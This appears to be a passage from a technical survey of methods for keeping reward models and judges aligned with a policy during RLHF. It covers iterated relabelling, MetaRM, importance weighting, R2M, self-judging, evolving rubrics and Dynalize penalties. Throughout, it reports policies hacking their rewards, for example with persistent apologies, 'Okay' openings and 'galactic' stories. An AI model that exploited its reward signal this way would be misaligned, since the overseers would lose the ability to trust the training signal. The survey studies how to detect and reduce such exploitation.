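Developers can continue training the judge during the run so that it keeps up with the policy, but they need information about the new responses. Fresh human labels are the most expensive source. Cheaper methods reuse the old labels or take signals from the policy itself, which in some systems is also the judge. Without an outside standard, the judge and the policy can drift together away from what people prefer.

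Most of the evidence comes from scalar reward models, so its relevance to pairwise judges is partly a matter of inference.

### Fresh labels in every round

The most direct method is to repeat the whole process of collecting labels, training a reward model and training a policy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied this method (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback). Each round has five steps:

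1. The current policy writes two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. An annotator marks the better response in each pair.
3. The developers combine the new pairs with those from earlier rounds and train a new reward model, always from the same initial checkpoint.
4. They use the new reward model alone or combine it with earlier ones.
5. They choose a starting point for the policy and train it against the reward.

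The reward models were scalar, with 70 or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. A gold model with 7 billion parameters replaced the human annotators. The team ran four rounds and used eight random seeds for nearly every method, so the results depend less on chance than most in this field.

In the first round, policies that moved beyond a KL divergence of about 200 ended with negative gold scores. By the fourth round, gold scores stayed positive at that distance under every method of carrying data over between rounds. Part of this gain came from fresher labels, because a version that trained each reward model on only the latest 1,000 pairs, the same number as in the first round, did much better than the first round.

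The number of labels also mattered. Keeping every pair, 4,000 by the fourth round, gave the highest gold scores, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. Drawing a fixed-size sample from all the rounds did slightly better than using the latest pairs alone. The experiment doesn't show how a reward model would do if developers collected all 4,000 labels before training the policy.

Combining reward models worked less well than combining data. With the smaller reward models, averaging the scores or the parameters of all the models so far did about as well as using the newest one alone. With the larger ones, by the fourth round, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score did nearly as well as keeping all the data.

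Wolf and colleagues also compared three ways to restart the policy. The safest was to return to the original supervised model in every round. Continuing from the latest policy worked badly, because a policy that had already learned to exploit one reward model seldom recovered under the next. Its responses also became less varied, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The compromise was to start from

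$$\theta_k^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{end}},$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. With $\eta = 0.5$, a round starts halfway between the previous round's first and last parameters. This improved steadily from round to round but could not rescue the worst runs.

Restarting the policy may also explain why old pairs remain useful. A restarted policy again produces the kinds of response it gave early in training, so the reward model still has to judge them well. The drawback is that each round discards what the policy learned in the previous one and keeps only the better reward model.

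The gains shrank after about three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth under every design. Even in later rounds, the learned and gold rewards diverged again once the policy's responses had moved beyond those in the latest dataset, so each set of labels supports a limited amount of further training. Using human annotators would be expensive, because four rounds of 1,000 pairs would take 12,000 comparisons with three annotators per pair, the minimum for HelpSteer3.

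Nothing in the procedure requires a scalar model. The labels are already comparisons, so developers could train a pairwise judge on them directly.

### Old labels and a wider spread of scores

In *MetaRM*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to adapt a scalar reward model without new labels. (StepFun's verifier of the same name is a different method.) At several stages of training, they sampled two responses from the policy to each of 1,000 prompts and calculated the difference between the two rewards. The variance of these differences fell during training, and they concluded that the reward model was becoming less able to distinguish between responses.

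The same pattern would appear if the responses had grown more alike, in which case smaller differences in reward would be correct. The measurement cannot distinguish between these explanations because nobody labelled the new responses.

MetaRM assumes that the reward model should separate them more. Each update has four steps:

1. The policy writes $k$ responses to a prompt, and the reward model scores them. Their separation is
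$$J(\theta) = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\big(|r_i - r_j|\big).$$
2. A trial step changes the reward model's parameters to increase the separation: $\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla J(\theta)$.
3. The algorithm calculates the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the old labelled pairs, using the trial parameters $\theta'$.
4. It applies the gradient of that loss to the original parameters: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta')$.

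The trial step itself is temporary. Its effect shows in the approximation

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta') \approx \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)\cdot\nabla J(\theta).$$

The last term is negative when a change that spreads out the new responses also improves the fit to the old labels. Training therefore favours parameters for which the same change does both.

Only the old labels constrain how the reward model orders the new responses. Two stories with scores of 1 and 3 contribute $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88, to the sum whichever is better. If the new stories differ mainly in a way that the old pairs did not cover, the reward model could spread their scores out in an arbitrary order. Encouraging a pairwise judge to give firm verdicts would be equivalent, and could turn a justified 50 per cent into a confident guess.

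Dou and colleagues applied the method to 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, alternating between updating the reward model and training the policy. People compared the results with the original supervised model on 100 prompts per task. These are the percentages of wins, with ties counted separately:

| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogue | 48 | 63 | 72 | 68 | – |
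| Helpful dialogue | 44 | 65 | 69 | 65 | – |
| Summaries | 54 | 57 | 63 | 77 | 69 |

The win rate fell in the last round of every task, and GPT-4's verdicts followed the same pattern. With only 100 prompts, any one of these falls could be due to chance. But in the fourth round of dialogue training, the reward kept rising while the policy's perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, began to fluctuate. Dou's team took this as a sign that the reward was no longer entirely reliable, and they needed GPT-4 or people to decide when to stop.

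The policy from MetaRM's best round also beat one trained with ordinary PPO. On harmless dialogue, for example, people preferred the MetaRM policy in 58 per cent of comparisons and the PPO policy in 18 per cent. The MetaRM policy had three rounds of training by then and the PPO policy apparently had one, so some of the advantage may come from the extra training.

### Old labels with new weights

Another way to reuse old pairs is to give more weight to those that resemble the current policy's output. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, took this approach with scalar reward models. They multiply the loss on each pair by an importance weight, which measures how much more or less probable the pair has become:

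$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_c \mid x)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_r \mid x)}.$$

Take the earlier example of the trite moral, with a β of 0.2. Training raised the share of stories with a moral from 1 to 60 per cent. Each such story is therefore 60 times as probable as before, while a story without a moral has $0.40/0.99$, or 0.404 times its old probability. A pair with exactly one moral gets a weight of $60 \times 0.404$, or about 24. The other weights follow in the same way:

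| Pair | Share of old pairs | Weight | Share of current pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No story has a moral | 98.01% | 0.16 | 16% |
| One story has a moral | 1.98% | 24 | 48% |
| Both stories have a moral | 0.01% | 3,600 | 36% |

Multiplying the old shares by the weights gives the current shares. If data were unlimited and readers' preferences had not changed, training on the weighted old pairs would therefore be equivalent to training on fresh pairs with fresh labels.

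The weights cause problems in datasets of realistic size. A set of 1,000 old pairs would typically contain 20 with one moral, 980 with none, and no pair with two, although pairs with two should now make up 36 per cent of the total. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is a standard measure of how much information remains. Here it is about 35, so the weighted pairs carry about as much information as 35 equally weighted ones. About one such dataset in ten would contain a pair with two morals, which would carry 85 per cent of the total weight and reduce the effective sample size to 1.4.

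Importance weighting has a variance problem, which is worse for whole texts because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token in two 50-token responses became 10 per cent more probable, the pair's weight would be $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800.

Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound that shows the cost. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the trained reward model's loss on the current policy's pairs exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

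$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

$W$ is the largest possible weight, $N$ the number of pairs and $C$ the largest possible loss on a pair. $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how flexible the reward model is and shrinks as $N$ grows. If $W$ rises tenfold, $N$ must rise a hundredfold to keep the second term the same.

The team reduced the variance by shrinking the differences between the weights. In the language experiments, they capped each raw weight at about 10 and then raised it to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of 10 into 1.002. A pair that had become $e^{100}$ times less probable would still have a weight of about 0.90. The pairs therefore had nearly equal influence, and little of the theoretical correction remained.

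The full procedure alternates between the two models:

1. Train a reward model on the labelled pairs and train the policy against it for 100,000 samples.
2. Calculate a weight for every old pair from the old and current policies' probabilities.
3. Retrain the reward model with those weights.
4. Make the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty, and resume training the policy.

A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters supplied the labels and scored the results. Averaged over three seeds, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained with three successive reward models beat the reference summaries of Reddit posts 73.6 per cent of the time, against 62.9 per cent with ordinary PPO. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model, the figures were 70.4 and 57.0 per cent. Using successive reward models lengthened a run by only about 19 per cent, from 549 to 653 minutes, because retraining a reward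 model is much quicker than generating responses.

A further test, with one seed, separated some of the changes:

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with a new KL reference but the original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two reward models | 68.6% |
| Full method, three reward models | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference accounts for about two thirds of the gain. The rest need not come from the weights either, because a newly trained reward model may make different mistakes, which interrupts the policy's exploitation of the old ones. Retraining the reward model with equal weights would test this, but the reported comparisons do not include such a run. Flattening the weights less had no consistent effect on win rates, which ranged from 70.0 to 74.4 per cent.

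The evidence for the weights themselves comes from a toy problem in which the policy picks points on a plane and a tiny neural network learns the reward. The team used the raw weights in this experiment. The network was too small to fit the whole reward surface, so it helped to concentrate on the region where the policy was currently picking points. After three rounds, the policy was close to the optimum.

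The formula would work for a pairwise judge because it applies to whole pairs, but it requires the probability that the old policy assigned to each response. People wrote the stories in LitBench, so no such probability exists. Developers would have to approximate it with a language model.

### Hidden states from the policy

For every token, a policy calculates a long vector called a hidden state, which it uses to predict the next token. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, feed these vectors to a scalar reward model, in a method called R2M. They found that hidden states were more similar between two preferred responses, or between two rejected ones, than between a preferred and a rejected response.

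R2M adds these steps to each round of policy training:

1. The policy writes a group of responses, and the program keeps the hidden states from its last layer.
2. An attention module combines them with the reward model's own representation of each response, and a scoring head turns the result into a reward.
3. After the policy update, the program collects new hidden states for the same responses.
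4. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group become a winner and a loser, and a Bradley–Terry loss on these pairs updates the attention module and the scoring head. The rest of the reward model stays frozen, which keeps the cost low.

The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with GRPO and tested it on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic comparison with reference responses. These win rates include a correction for length:

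| Reward model during training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Frozen | 29.5% |
| Hidden states added, but no updates | 25.6% |
| Scoring head updated, no hidden states | 32.0% |
| Full R2M | 35.6% |

The reward model also became more accurate, matching 72.3 per cent of labels on a fixed test set before the change and 78.6 per cent after training with R2M. In a separate run with a different algorithm, replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 25.4 per cent, which suggests that the hidden states carry useful information.

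The labels are less convincing, because they come from the reward model's own scores. If the model's errors were independent noise as large as the spread in quality, it would rank about 75 per cent of random pairs correctly. For the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses, the figure would be about 96 per cent, so training on these extreme pairs could improve the model. If the error is systematic, selecting extreme pairs makes the labels less reliable, because the response that benefits most from the error is likely to be labelled the winner.

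Huang and colleagues give an example of such an error, in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The policy began to apologise persistently, and training collapsed. They use the case to illustrate the problem and do not show that R2M fixes it. Under R2M's labelling rule, an apologetic response with the highest score would count as the winner, and the update would strengthen the preference for apologies.

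Hidden states could help a reward model recognise this behaviour. In another test, the team sorted responses by hand into those that exploited the reward and those that did not. The average similarity between hidden states was 0.67 among the exploitative responses, 0.75 among the normal ones, and 0.45 between the two groups. Even if a reward model could recognise exploitation, it would still have to learn from the labels to penalise it.

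R2M's loss has a second part, meant to stop the scores from bunching together. It standardises the rewards in a group, converts them into probabilities $p_j$ with a softmax, and reduces their entropy, $-\sum_j p_j \log p_j$. As written, this cannot detect bunching, because standardising removes differences in spread, as it does in GRPO. Instead, the term favours a single response that stands out above the others. For four responses, the entropy is 0.79 when one is better than three equal ones and 1.21 when one is worse. Removing the term lowered the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 32.3 per cent, so it may help for a different reason from the one intended.

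The theory behind R2M is also limited. It bounds the reward error by $C + DL$ for an ordinary reward model and by $\sqrt{1-\gamma}\,C + DL$ for R2M, where $D$ measures the distribution shift, $L$ the reward's sensitivity to changes in the text, $C$ the possible error from lacking the policy's hidden states, and $\gamma$ how closely the combined hidden states match ideal ones. R2M's bound is lower, but that does not prove its error is smaller, and the $DL$ term, which grows with distribution shift, is the same in both bounds.

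### The policy as its own judge

When one model is both policy and judge, training the policy also updates the judge because they share parameters. Moonshot AI, a Chinese laboratory, used this approach to train the language model Kimi K2 on open-ended tasks. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes how the model writes several responses to a prompt, then acts as a critic and compares them in pairs against written rubrics to produce the reward. Moonshot first trained the critic on preference data so that it could judge responses before reinforcement learning began.

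To keep the critic calibrated, Moonshot also trains it during the run on tasks whose answers a program can check. The program marks the current policy's answers, which provides reliable, up-to-date labels without human annotators. Moonshot reasons that a critic that improves on these tasks will also judge open-ended responses better.

Corrections from checkable tasks probably carry over to open-ended ones when the same fault affects both. Training will correct a critic that overrates confident but wrong answers in mathematics, and the critic may then give less credit to confident claims in an essay. But a preference for trite morals could grow stronger even while the critic judged every mathematical answer correctly, because no checkable task would contradict it.

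Wu, Zhao and their co-authors let a program's verdict constrain self-judging more tightly. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, trained agents that fix faults in software. Tests mark each attempt as a pass or a failure, which gives GRPO nothing to learn from when every attempt in a group fails. Their method, Behavioral Self-Rewarding, asks the current policy which failed attempts came closer:

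1. The policy makes several attempts at a task, and the tests divide them into passes and failures.
2. The same model compares failed attempts in pairs. It reads a summary of each attempt's actions, along with a correct solution that it could not use while working, and says whether its preference is slight, clear or strong.
3. A Bradley–Terry model turns the verdicts into scores, with more weight on strong preferences.
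4. The program ignores scores close to the average and converts the rest into a number $q_i$ between −1 and 1.

The final reward is

$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if attempt } i \text{ passes,} \\ 0.15\,q_i & \text{if it fails.} \end{cases}$$

A failed attempt can earn at most 0.15, so no verdict can rank it above a passing one. A Swiss tournament reduces the comparisons for a group of eight failures from 28 to 20.

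The limit of 0.15 keeps passes ranked above failures, but it doesn't always keep the judge's influence small. In a group with only failures, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel the limit, just as it cancelled the consistency bonus for thinking judges.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, self-judging raised the success rate of a 14-billion-parameter model from 31.0 to 33.2 per cent after 270 training steps and from 32.1 to 34.7 per cent after 400. A 32-billion-parameter model improved from 34.4 to 35.5 per cent. Random bonuses in the same range left the smaller model at 30.9 per cent, so the content of the verdicts mattered. The smaller gains are less certain because the reported variation comes from repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs.

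The advantage did not shrink between 270 and 400 steps, so these results show no harm from changes in the judge. This may be because the tests determined how passes ranked against failures, and the correct solution gave the judge information that the policy lacked. Wu and colleagues could also measure success with tests that did not depend on the judge, whereas a short story has no such tests and no correct solution.

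### How judge and policy drift together

Suppose a judge gives stories with a trite moral a 60 per cent chance of beating equally good stories without one, when the right figure is 50. If developers retrain the judge on its own verdicts, always labelling the more probable winner as better, the story with the moral wins every such pair and the judge's estimate moves towards 100 per cent.

Sampling the labels from the judge's probabilities is less harmful, because the moral then wins about 60 pairs in 100 and the error stays the same on average. In any single run, however, the error changes randomly from round to round. With 100 pairs per round, the share of wins has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, and each round starts from the share the previous one produced. If the judge matches its labels exactly each time, its preference eventually reaches 0 or 100 per cent and stays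 there, with a 60 per cent chance of ending at 100. Population geneticists call this process genetic drift.

Training the policy at the same time makes the error harder to correct, because pairs in which only one story has a moral become rare once most of the policy's stories have one. Developers would then have to add stories from earlier versions of the policy or from people, which is another reason to keep old data.

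Automatic labels can have this problem even when they don't come from the judge. Ackermann and colleagues tested an existing method that samples ten responses from the current policy, groups those with the same meaning, and labels a response from the largest group as better than one from another group. On the Reddit summaries, the policy trained with this method won 57.1 per cent of comparisons with the references, compared with 62.9 per cent for ordinary PPO, although results varied widely between seeds. Agreement between answers can indicate correctness when a question has one answer, but for stories the same rule would reward the most common plot and reduce variety further.

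In *CORE*, a study of video generation, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) kept retraining a scalar reward model on the generator's latest videos, but average quality on a standard benchmark still fell from 83.6 to 73.4 between steps 300 and 750. A version that also anchored the generator, by tying its rewards and internal features to those of real videos, scored 84.1 at step 600.

For writing, the closest equivalent is a set of human-labelled pairs that developers keep out of training. It should include stories from several stages of the run. With 1,000 pairs and a judge that is about 80 per cent accurate, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious decline but not a slow one.

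Developers can also keep every version of the judge. If the reward rises after they update it, they can run the old and new versions on the same pairs of stories, each pairing one written before the update with one written after. If both versions prefer the later stories, the rise does not depend on the change of judge, although both may share an error. If only the new version prefers them, either it has learned to recognise a real improvement or its standards have drifted with the policy, and human readers have to decide which.

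## Criteria and penalties revised during training

Instead of retraining a judge's parameters, developers can revise its written instructions, such as the criteria for comparing responses or the faults that reduce a response's reward. A new instruction can take effect within a few training steps, and people can read it. But a person or model first has to identify what the old instructions don't cover.

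### Criteria written for each pair

*Open Rubric System* describes a pairwise judge that writes new criteria for every comparison. The judge is an ordinary language model with no special training. It follows a "meta-rubric", a text on how to choose and weight criteria and which faults are unacceptable. Each comparison has four steps:

1. The judge lists the main differences between the two responses.
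2. It turns those differences into criteria and gives each one a weight.
3. It compares the responses on each criterion, from −2 (the first is much worse) to 2 (the first is much better).
4. A program outside the judge averages the results.

With $w_k$ as the weight of criterion $k$ and $v_k$ as the result, the final score is

$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Suppose two stories are compared on their endings, dialogue and fit to the prompt, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. If the first story gets 1, −1 and 2 on these criteria, its score is $(3 - 2 + 2)/6$, or 0.5. Developers can see that it won despite weaker dialogue.

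During policy training, the judge compares each response with a random one from the same group, as in BRPO, which several of the same developers had designed. A program then adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each requirement it can check, such as a word limit. The meta-rubric doesn't change during training, but the team had refined it beforehand by searching for edits that raised its agreement with about 2,000 human-labelled pairs. The criteria still change with the policy, because the judge derives them from the responses it compares.

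The team removed parts of the system and measured accuracy on RewardBench 2 and on a set of Chinese preference pairs, using the same 235-billion-parameter judge:

| Version | RewardBench 2 | Chinese pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| No list of differences | 88.9% | 80.6% |
| Criteria written before seeing the responses | 86.2% | 75.5% |
| Responses scored one at a time | 86.1% | 76.2% |
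| Unrefined meta-rubric | 85.4% | 74.6% |

The evidence from policy training is weaker. A policy trained with the full system averaged 71.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 69.4 when the system scored responses one at a time and 68.4 with a scalar reward model. Most of the lead over the scalar model came from JudgeMark, a test of how well a model judges writing, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, the score fell from 82.2 to 81.2. Judging occupied 128 GPUs and took 45 per cent of the time in each training step, more than generating the responses.

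A judge that can see both responses may pick a favourite and then write criteria to justify the choice. The team acknowledges that listing the differences first reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

### Criteria added in stages

In Rubric Curriculum RL, Motwani and colleagues write their criteria in advance and introduce them gradually. The judge is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. For each prompt, the policy writes eight stories, and the judge compares every pair on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence or character development. A story's reward on that criterion is its win rate.

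A new criterion joins every 100 steps. It gets half the total weight, and the older ones share the rest. If $R^{(m)}$ is the win rate on criterion $m$ and $k$ criteria are active, the reward for $k > 1$ is

$$R = \frac{1}{2}R^{(k)} + \frac{1}{2(k-1)}\sum_{m=1}^{k-1} R^{(m)}.$$

With five active criteria, the newest has a weight of 50 per cent and each of the others 12.5 per cent.

The interval of 100 steps comes from a separate experiment, in which the team trained each model on a single criterion for 200 steps. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall story quality peaked around step 100 and then declined. Training on a single criterion therefore helps at first but soon lowers overall quality, even when the policy really is getting better at that criterion.

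Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, and preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model to the original in 70.5 per cent of comparisons. Few studies of judges have human results on this scale. The annotators did not compare it with models trained in other ways, so the evidence on what caused the improvement comes from automatic tests. On FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 judged the stories, the win rates against the original model were:

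| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Separate scores, all criteria at once | 57.5% |
| Separate scores, criteria in stages | 55.7% |
| Pairwise comparison, all criteria at once | 69.6% |
| Pairwise comparison, criteria in stages | 73.9% |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 50.5% |

For fiction, most of the gain came from comparing responses in pairs. Staging the criteria added about four points with pairwise comparison and none when responses were scored separately. Each FictionBench evaluation uses only 40 pairs of stories, judged seven times each, so the four-point difference could be due to chance. Adding a KL penalty removed almost all of the gain on this benchmark, which fits the earlier point that the penalty restrains good changes as well as bad ones.

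Medical questions gave the opposite result. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, training on all the criteria at once with separate scores improved the original model's score by 8.3 per cent. Introducing the criteria in stages raised the improvement to 13.4 per cent, and adding pairwise comparison raised it only to 14.6 per cent. Motwani and colleagues suggest that medical criteria, such as whether a response lists a treatment's side effects, are concrete enough to score without a comparison.

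The order of the criteria mattered little. Three random orders gave FictionBench win rates of 73.9, 79.6 and 81.0 per cent, none worse than the planned order. The benefit may therefore come from changing the target rather than from any particular sequence. If so, the benefit may not last, because the schedule has only 13 criteria. The last is added at step 1,200, and the published training curves end around step 1,300. By then the judge has to make 364 judgements per prompt (28 pairs on 13 criteria), even if it compares each pair in only one order.

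### Criteria from the latest responses

Neither the order nor the timing of those criteria depends on what the policy is doing wrong. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, look for new criteria in the policy's current responses. One of their examples is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a criterion that rewards any mention of limewater turning milky. A response that adds an irrelevant remark about solubility gets the same full score as one that doesn't. Their method adds criteria at every training step:

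1. The current policy and a control model each write eight responses to a prompt. The control is either the original model or the policy from the previous step.
2. A language model, o3-mini, compares eight pairs, each with one response from the policy and one from the control, and looks for differences that the existing criteria don't cover.
3. It turns the meaningful differences into weighted criteria, and a second pass removes duplicates. About eight remain.
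4. GPT-4.1-mini marks each response on every old and new criterion, and GRPO uses the weighted total as the reward.

The comparisons serve only to find criteria, and the final scoring treats each response separately. The team trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on general requests, starting from criteria that people had written. These are the win rates on two benchmarks:

| Criteria in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
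|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Human-written only | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
| Added from single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| Added from comparisons with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| Added from comparisons with the previous policy | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Comparing two responses produced more useful criteria than reading one. But correcting for length reduces the improvement over the original model from about 25 percentage points to 2 or 3. Much of the uncorrected gain may therefore reflect longer responses.

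Rezaei and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for adding criteria. Suppose true quality is a weighted list of criteria and the written list omits some of them. If $g^*$ is the policy gradient under true quality and $g$ the gradient under the written list, then

$$\lVert g^* - g \rVert \le G \sum_{k \in \text{missing}} |w_k|,$$

where $G$ is the root-mean-square size of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Every correct addition removes a term from the sum. The result assumes that the criteria on the list have the right weights and that the grader applies them correctly. It doesn't cover the harm that a mistaken criterion could do.

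In principle, the original model is the safer control, because it may lack a fault that has become common in the policy's responses. The previous policy probably has the same fault, so comparing against it would not reveal the fault. The two controls gave similar results here, so such faults may have been rare in these runs.

### Rewriting the whole scoring procedure

A new criterion may have little effect if the scoring method dilutes it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRS*, give the example of a response with unsupported statistics. If a judge gives one overall score, adding a criterion about evidence may leave that score high, whereas a separate deduction would lower it directly. In EvoRS, a language-model agent called the designer can therefore change the criteria, the way the judge scores them and the way a program combines the scores. It starts from a single judge that gives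 one score per response, and every five training steps it considers a revision:

1. The designer reads recent responses and a record of how each one earned its reward.
2. It looks for the main problem, such as an exploit, a fault that the procedure misses, or scores that have bunched together, and proposes several changes. If the evidence is unclear, it proposes none.
3. The system applies the current procedure and each proposed one to the same recent responses.
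4. It adopts the version that best corrects the problem while preserving the rewards of sound responses and the differences between responses to the same prompt. If no version is better, it keeps the current one.
5. The designer stores the outcome for use in later revisions.

EvoRS was tested by training Qwen3-4B on writing and on role-play, with three other language models grading the results. On writing, EvoRS raised the score from 54.9 to 57.0, while four other methods reached 56.2 to 56.5. On role-play, EvoRS raised the score from 60.9 to 65.7, while the other four all lowered it, to between 58.6 and 60.0. One of the four was *Open Rubric System*, which had a much smaller judge and policy here than in its own tests.

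The team also checked the writing for exploits it had defined in advance and hidden from the designer. Their rate was 7.7 per cent before training, 6.5 per cent after training with EvoRS, and 10.1 to 14.7 per cent after training with the other methods.

Removing parts of EvoRS had little effect on writing and a large effect on role-play:

| Version | Writing | Role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Full EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 |
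| No option to reject every change | 56.8 | 63.9 |
| No selection among proposed changes | 57.0 | 62.5 |
| No memory of earlier revisions | 56.9 | 62.4 |
| Revisions to criteria only | 56.6 | 61.2 |
| Final procedure used from the start | 56.3 | 60.6 |

The last row shows that using the final procedure throughout a new run left role-play slightly worse than before training, even though the procedure included everything the designer had learned. The procedure may have suited only responses from late in training, or a policy may be able to exploit any procedure that stays fixed for a whole run. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

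### Penalties on top of a reward model

Written criteria replace the learned reward in all these methods. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, keep the learned reward and write down only its mistakes. Their method, Dynalize, starts from a scalar Bradley–Terry reward model, so its results bear on pairwise judges only indirectly. Each response earns

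$$R = S - \lambda n,$$

where $S$ is the reward model's score and $n$ is the number of faults in the response that carry a penalty at that point in training. The team calls the list of current penalties the penalty buffer, and it set $\lambda$ to 0.5. Two language models do the extra work.

Every five steps, the proposer, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses, two from each of 16 groups, with their scores and a label showing whether each scored above its group's average. It looks for new faults among the high-scoring responses, because training already discourages the low-scoring ones. A proposed penalty needs examples from at least two groups, and a further check rejects it if an existing penalty covers the same behaviour. Each round adds at most one penalty. The system drops a penalty when the fault no longer appears in any of the responses it samples.

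The judge, the smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every response against the whole list in one pass. The proposer runs in the background, so it doesn't delay training.

A group of four counselling replies shows how penalties can reverse an update:

| Reply | Reward model's score | Faults | Reward | Advantage without penalties | Advantage with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 | 3 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
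| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.1 |

Reply A goes from the most encouraged to the most discouraged. The team subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a penalty has the same effect whether the group's scores are similar or widely spread.

The method could work with a pairwise judge if developers subtracted the penalties from win rates, but they would have to reduce $\lambda$. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so a penalty of 0.5 would give a response that won every match the same score as an unpenalised response that won half of them.

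### What happened with and without penalties

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps on each of two tasks, counselling and fiction. For counselling, they used a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences and tested the policy on MindEval, in which one language model plays a patient and another rates the conversation from 1 to 6. For fiction, they used the prompts and a scalar reward model from LitBench and tested the policy on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which scores stories out of 100.

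| Task and reward | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Writing, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When the policy was trained on the reward model alone, the reward model's score kept rising after quality began to fall. Adding penalties raised peak quality and made the later fall much smaller, but both runs still ended below their peaks. Some of the remaining fall may be chance, as with any decline measured from a peak.

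GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and rated the results, so it might have favoured responses without the faults it had listed. The team had two other models rate the same counselling conversations. Late in training, Dynalize led by 0.46 points in one model's ratings and 0.64 in the other's, compared with 0.45 in GLM 5.2's. The lead therefore did not depend on using GLM 5.2 as the judge, but people might still rate the conversations differently.

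The proposer found 20 faults in counselling and 15 in writing. The counselling faults included asking several questions at once, offering the patient several options and explaining psychology that nobody had asked about. Most are harmless in a single reply but become a problem when they appear everywhere. With the reward model alone, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60 per cent. In the Dynalize run, the share grew similarly until the proposer wrote a penalty that covered this opening, then fell.

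By the end of training with the reward model alone, the stories had converged on a theme, and almost every one contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. The Dynalize run had gained a penalty at step 40 for plots that escalate to a cosmic scale.

Patterns also spread into the policy's reasoning, which the reward model never reads. In the writing run without penalties, the share of reasoning passages that named r/WritingPrompts, the source of the prompts, rose from 1 to 59 per cent. The policy writes its reasoning before its response, so training can reinforce whatever reasoning tends to precede a high-scoring story.

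The team lengthened the conversations so that the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient. The reward model could then see earlier replies and might score repetition lower. MindEval scores still rose and then fell when the policy was trained with the reward model alone, but stayed high when penalties were added.

### One retraining or several

A list of known faults can also be used to create training data for a better reward model. Baldo and colleagues used the counselling run to build about 15,000 new pairs. In each pair, the preferred reply had none of the listed faults and scored in the top quarter under the old reward model, while the rejected reply had at least one fault. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original ones, retrained the reward model and trained a new policy against it.

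The quality of the policy's replies again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. Most of the faults the proposer found in this run were new. The reward model's accuracy on its test set had barely changed, from 78.48 to 78.61 per cent, so it did not indicate that the policy would exploit different faults.

Wolf and colleagues had better results from repeated retraining, with less overoptimisation in later rounds, although the gains levelled off after about three. The two experiments differ in several ways:

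| | Baldo and colleagues | Wolf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Once | Three times after the first round |
| New labels | From listed faults and the old model's scores | From a gold model comparing fresh responses |
| Size of policy | 35 billion parameters | 410 million parameters |
| Measure of quality | A separate benchmark | The gold model that supplied the labels |

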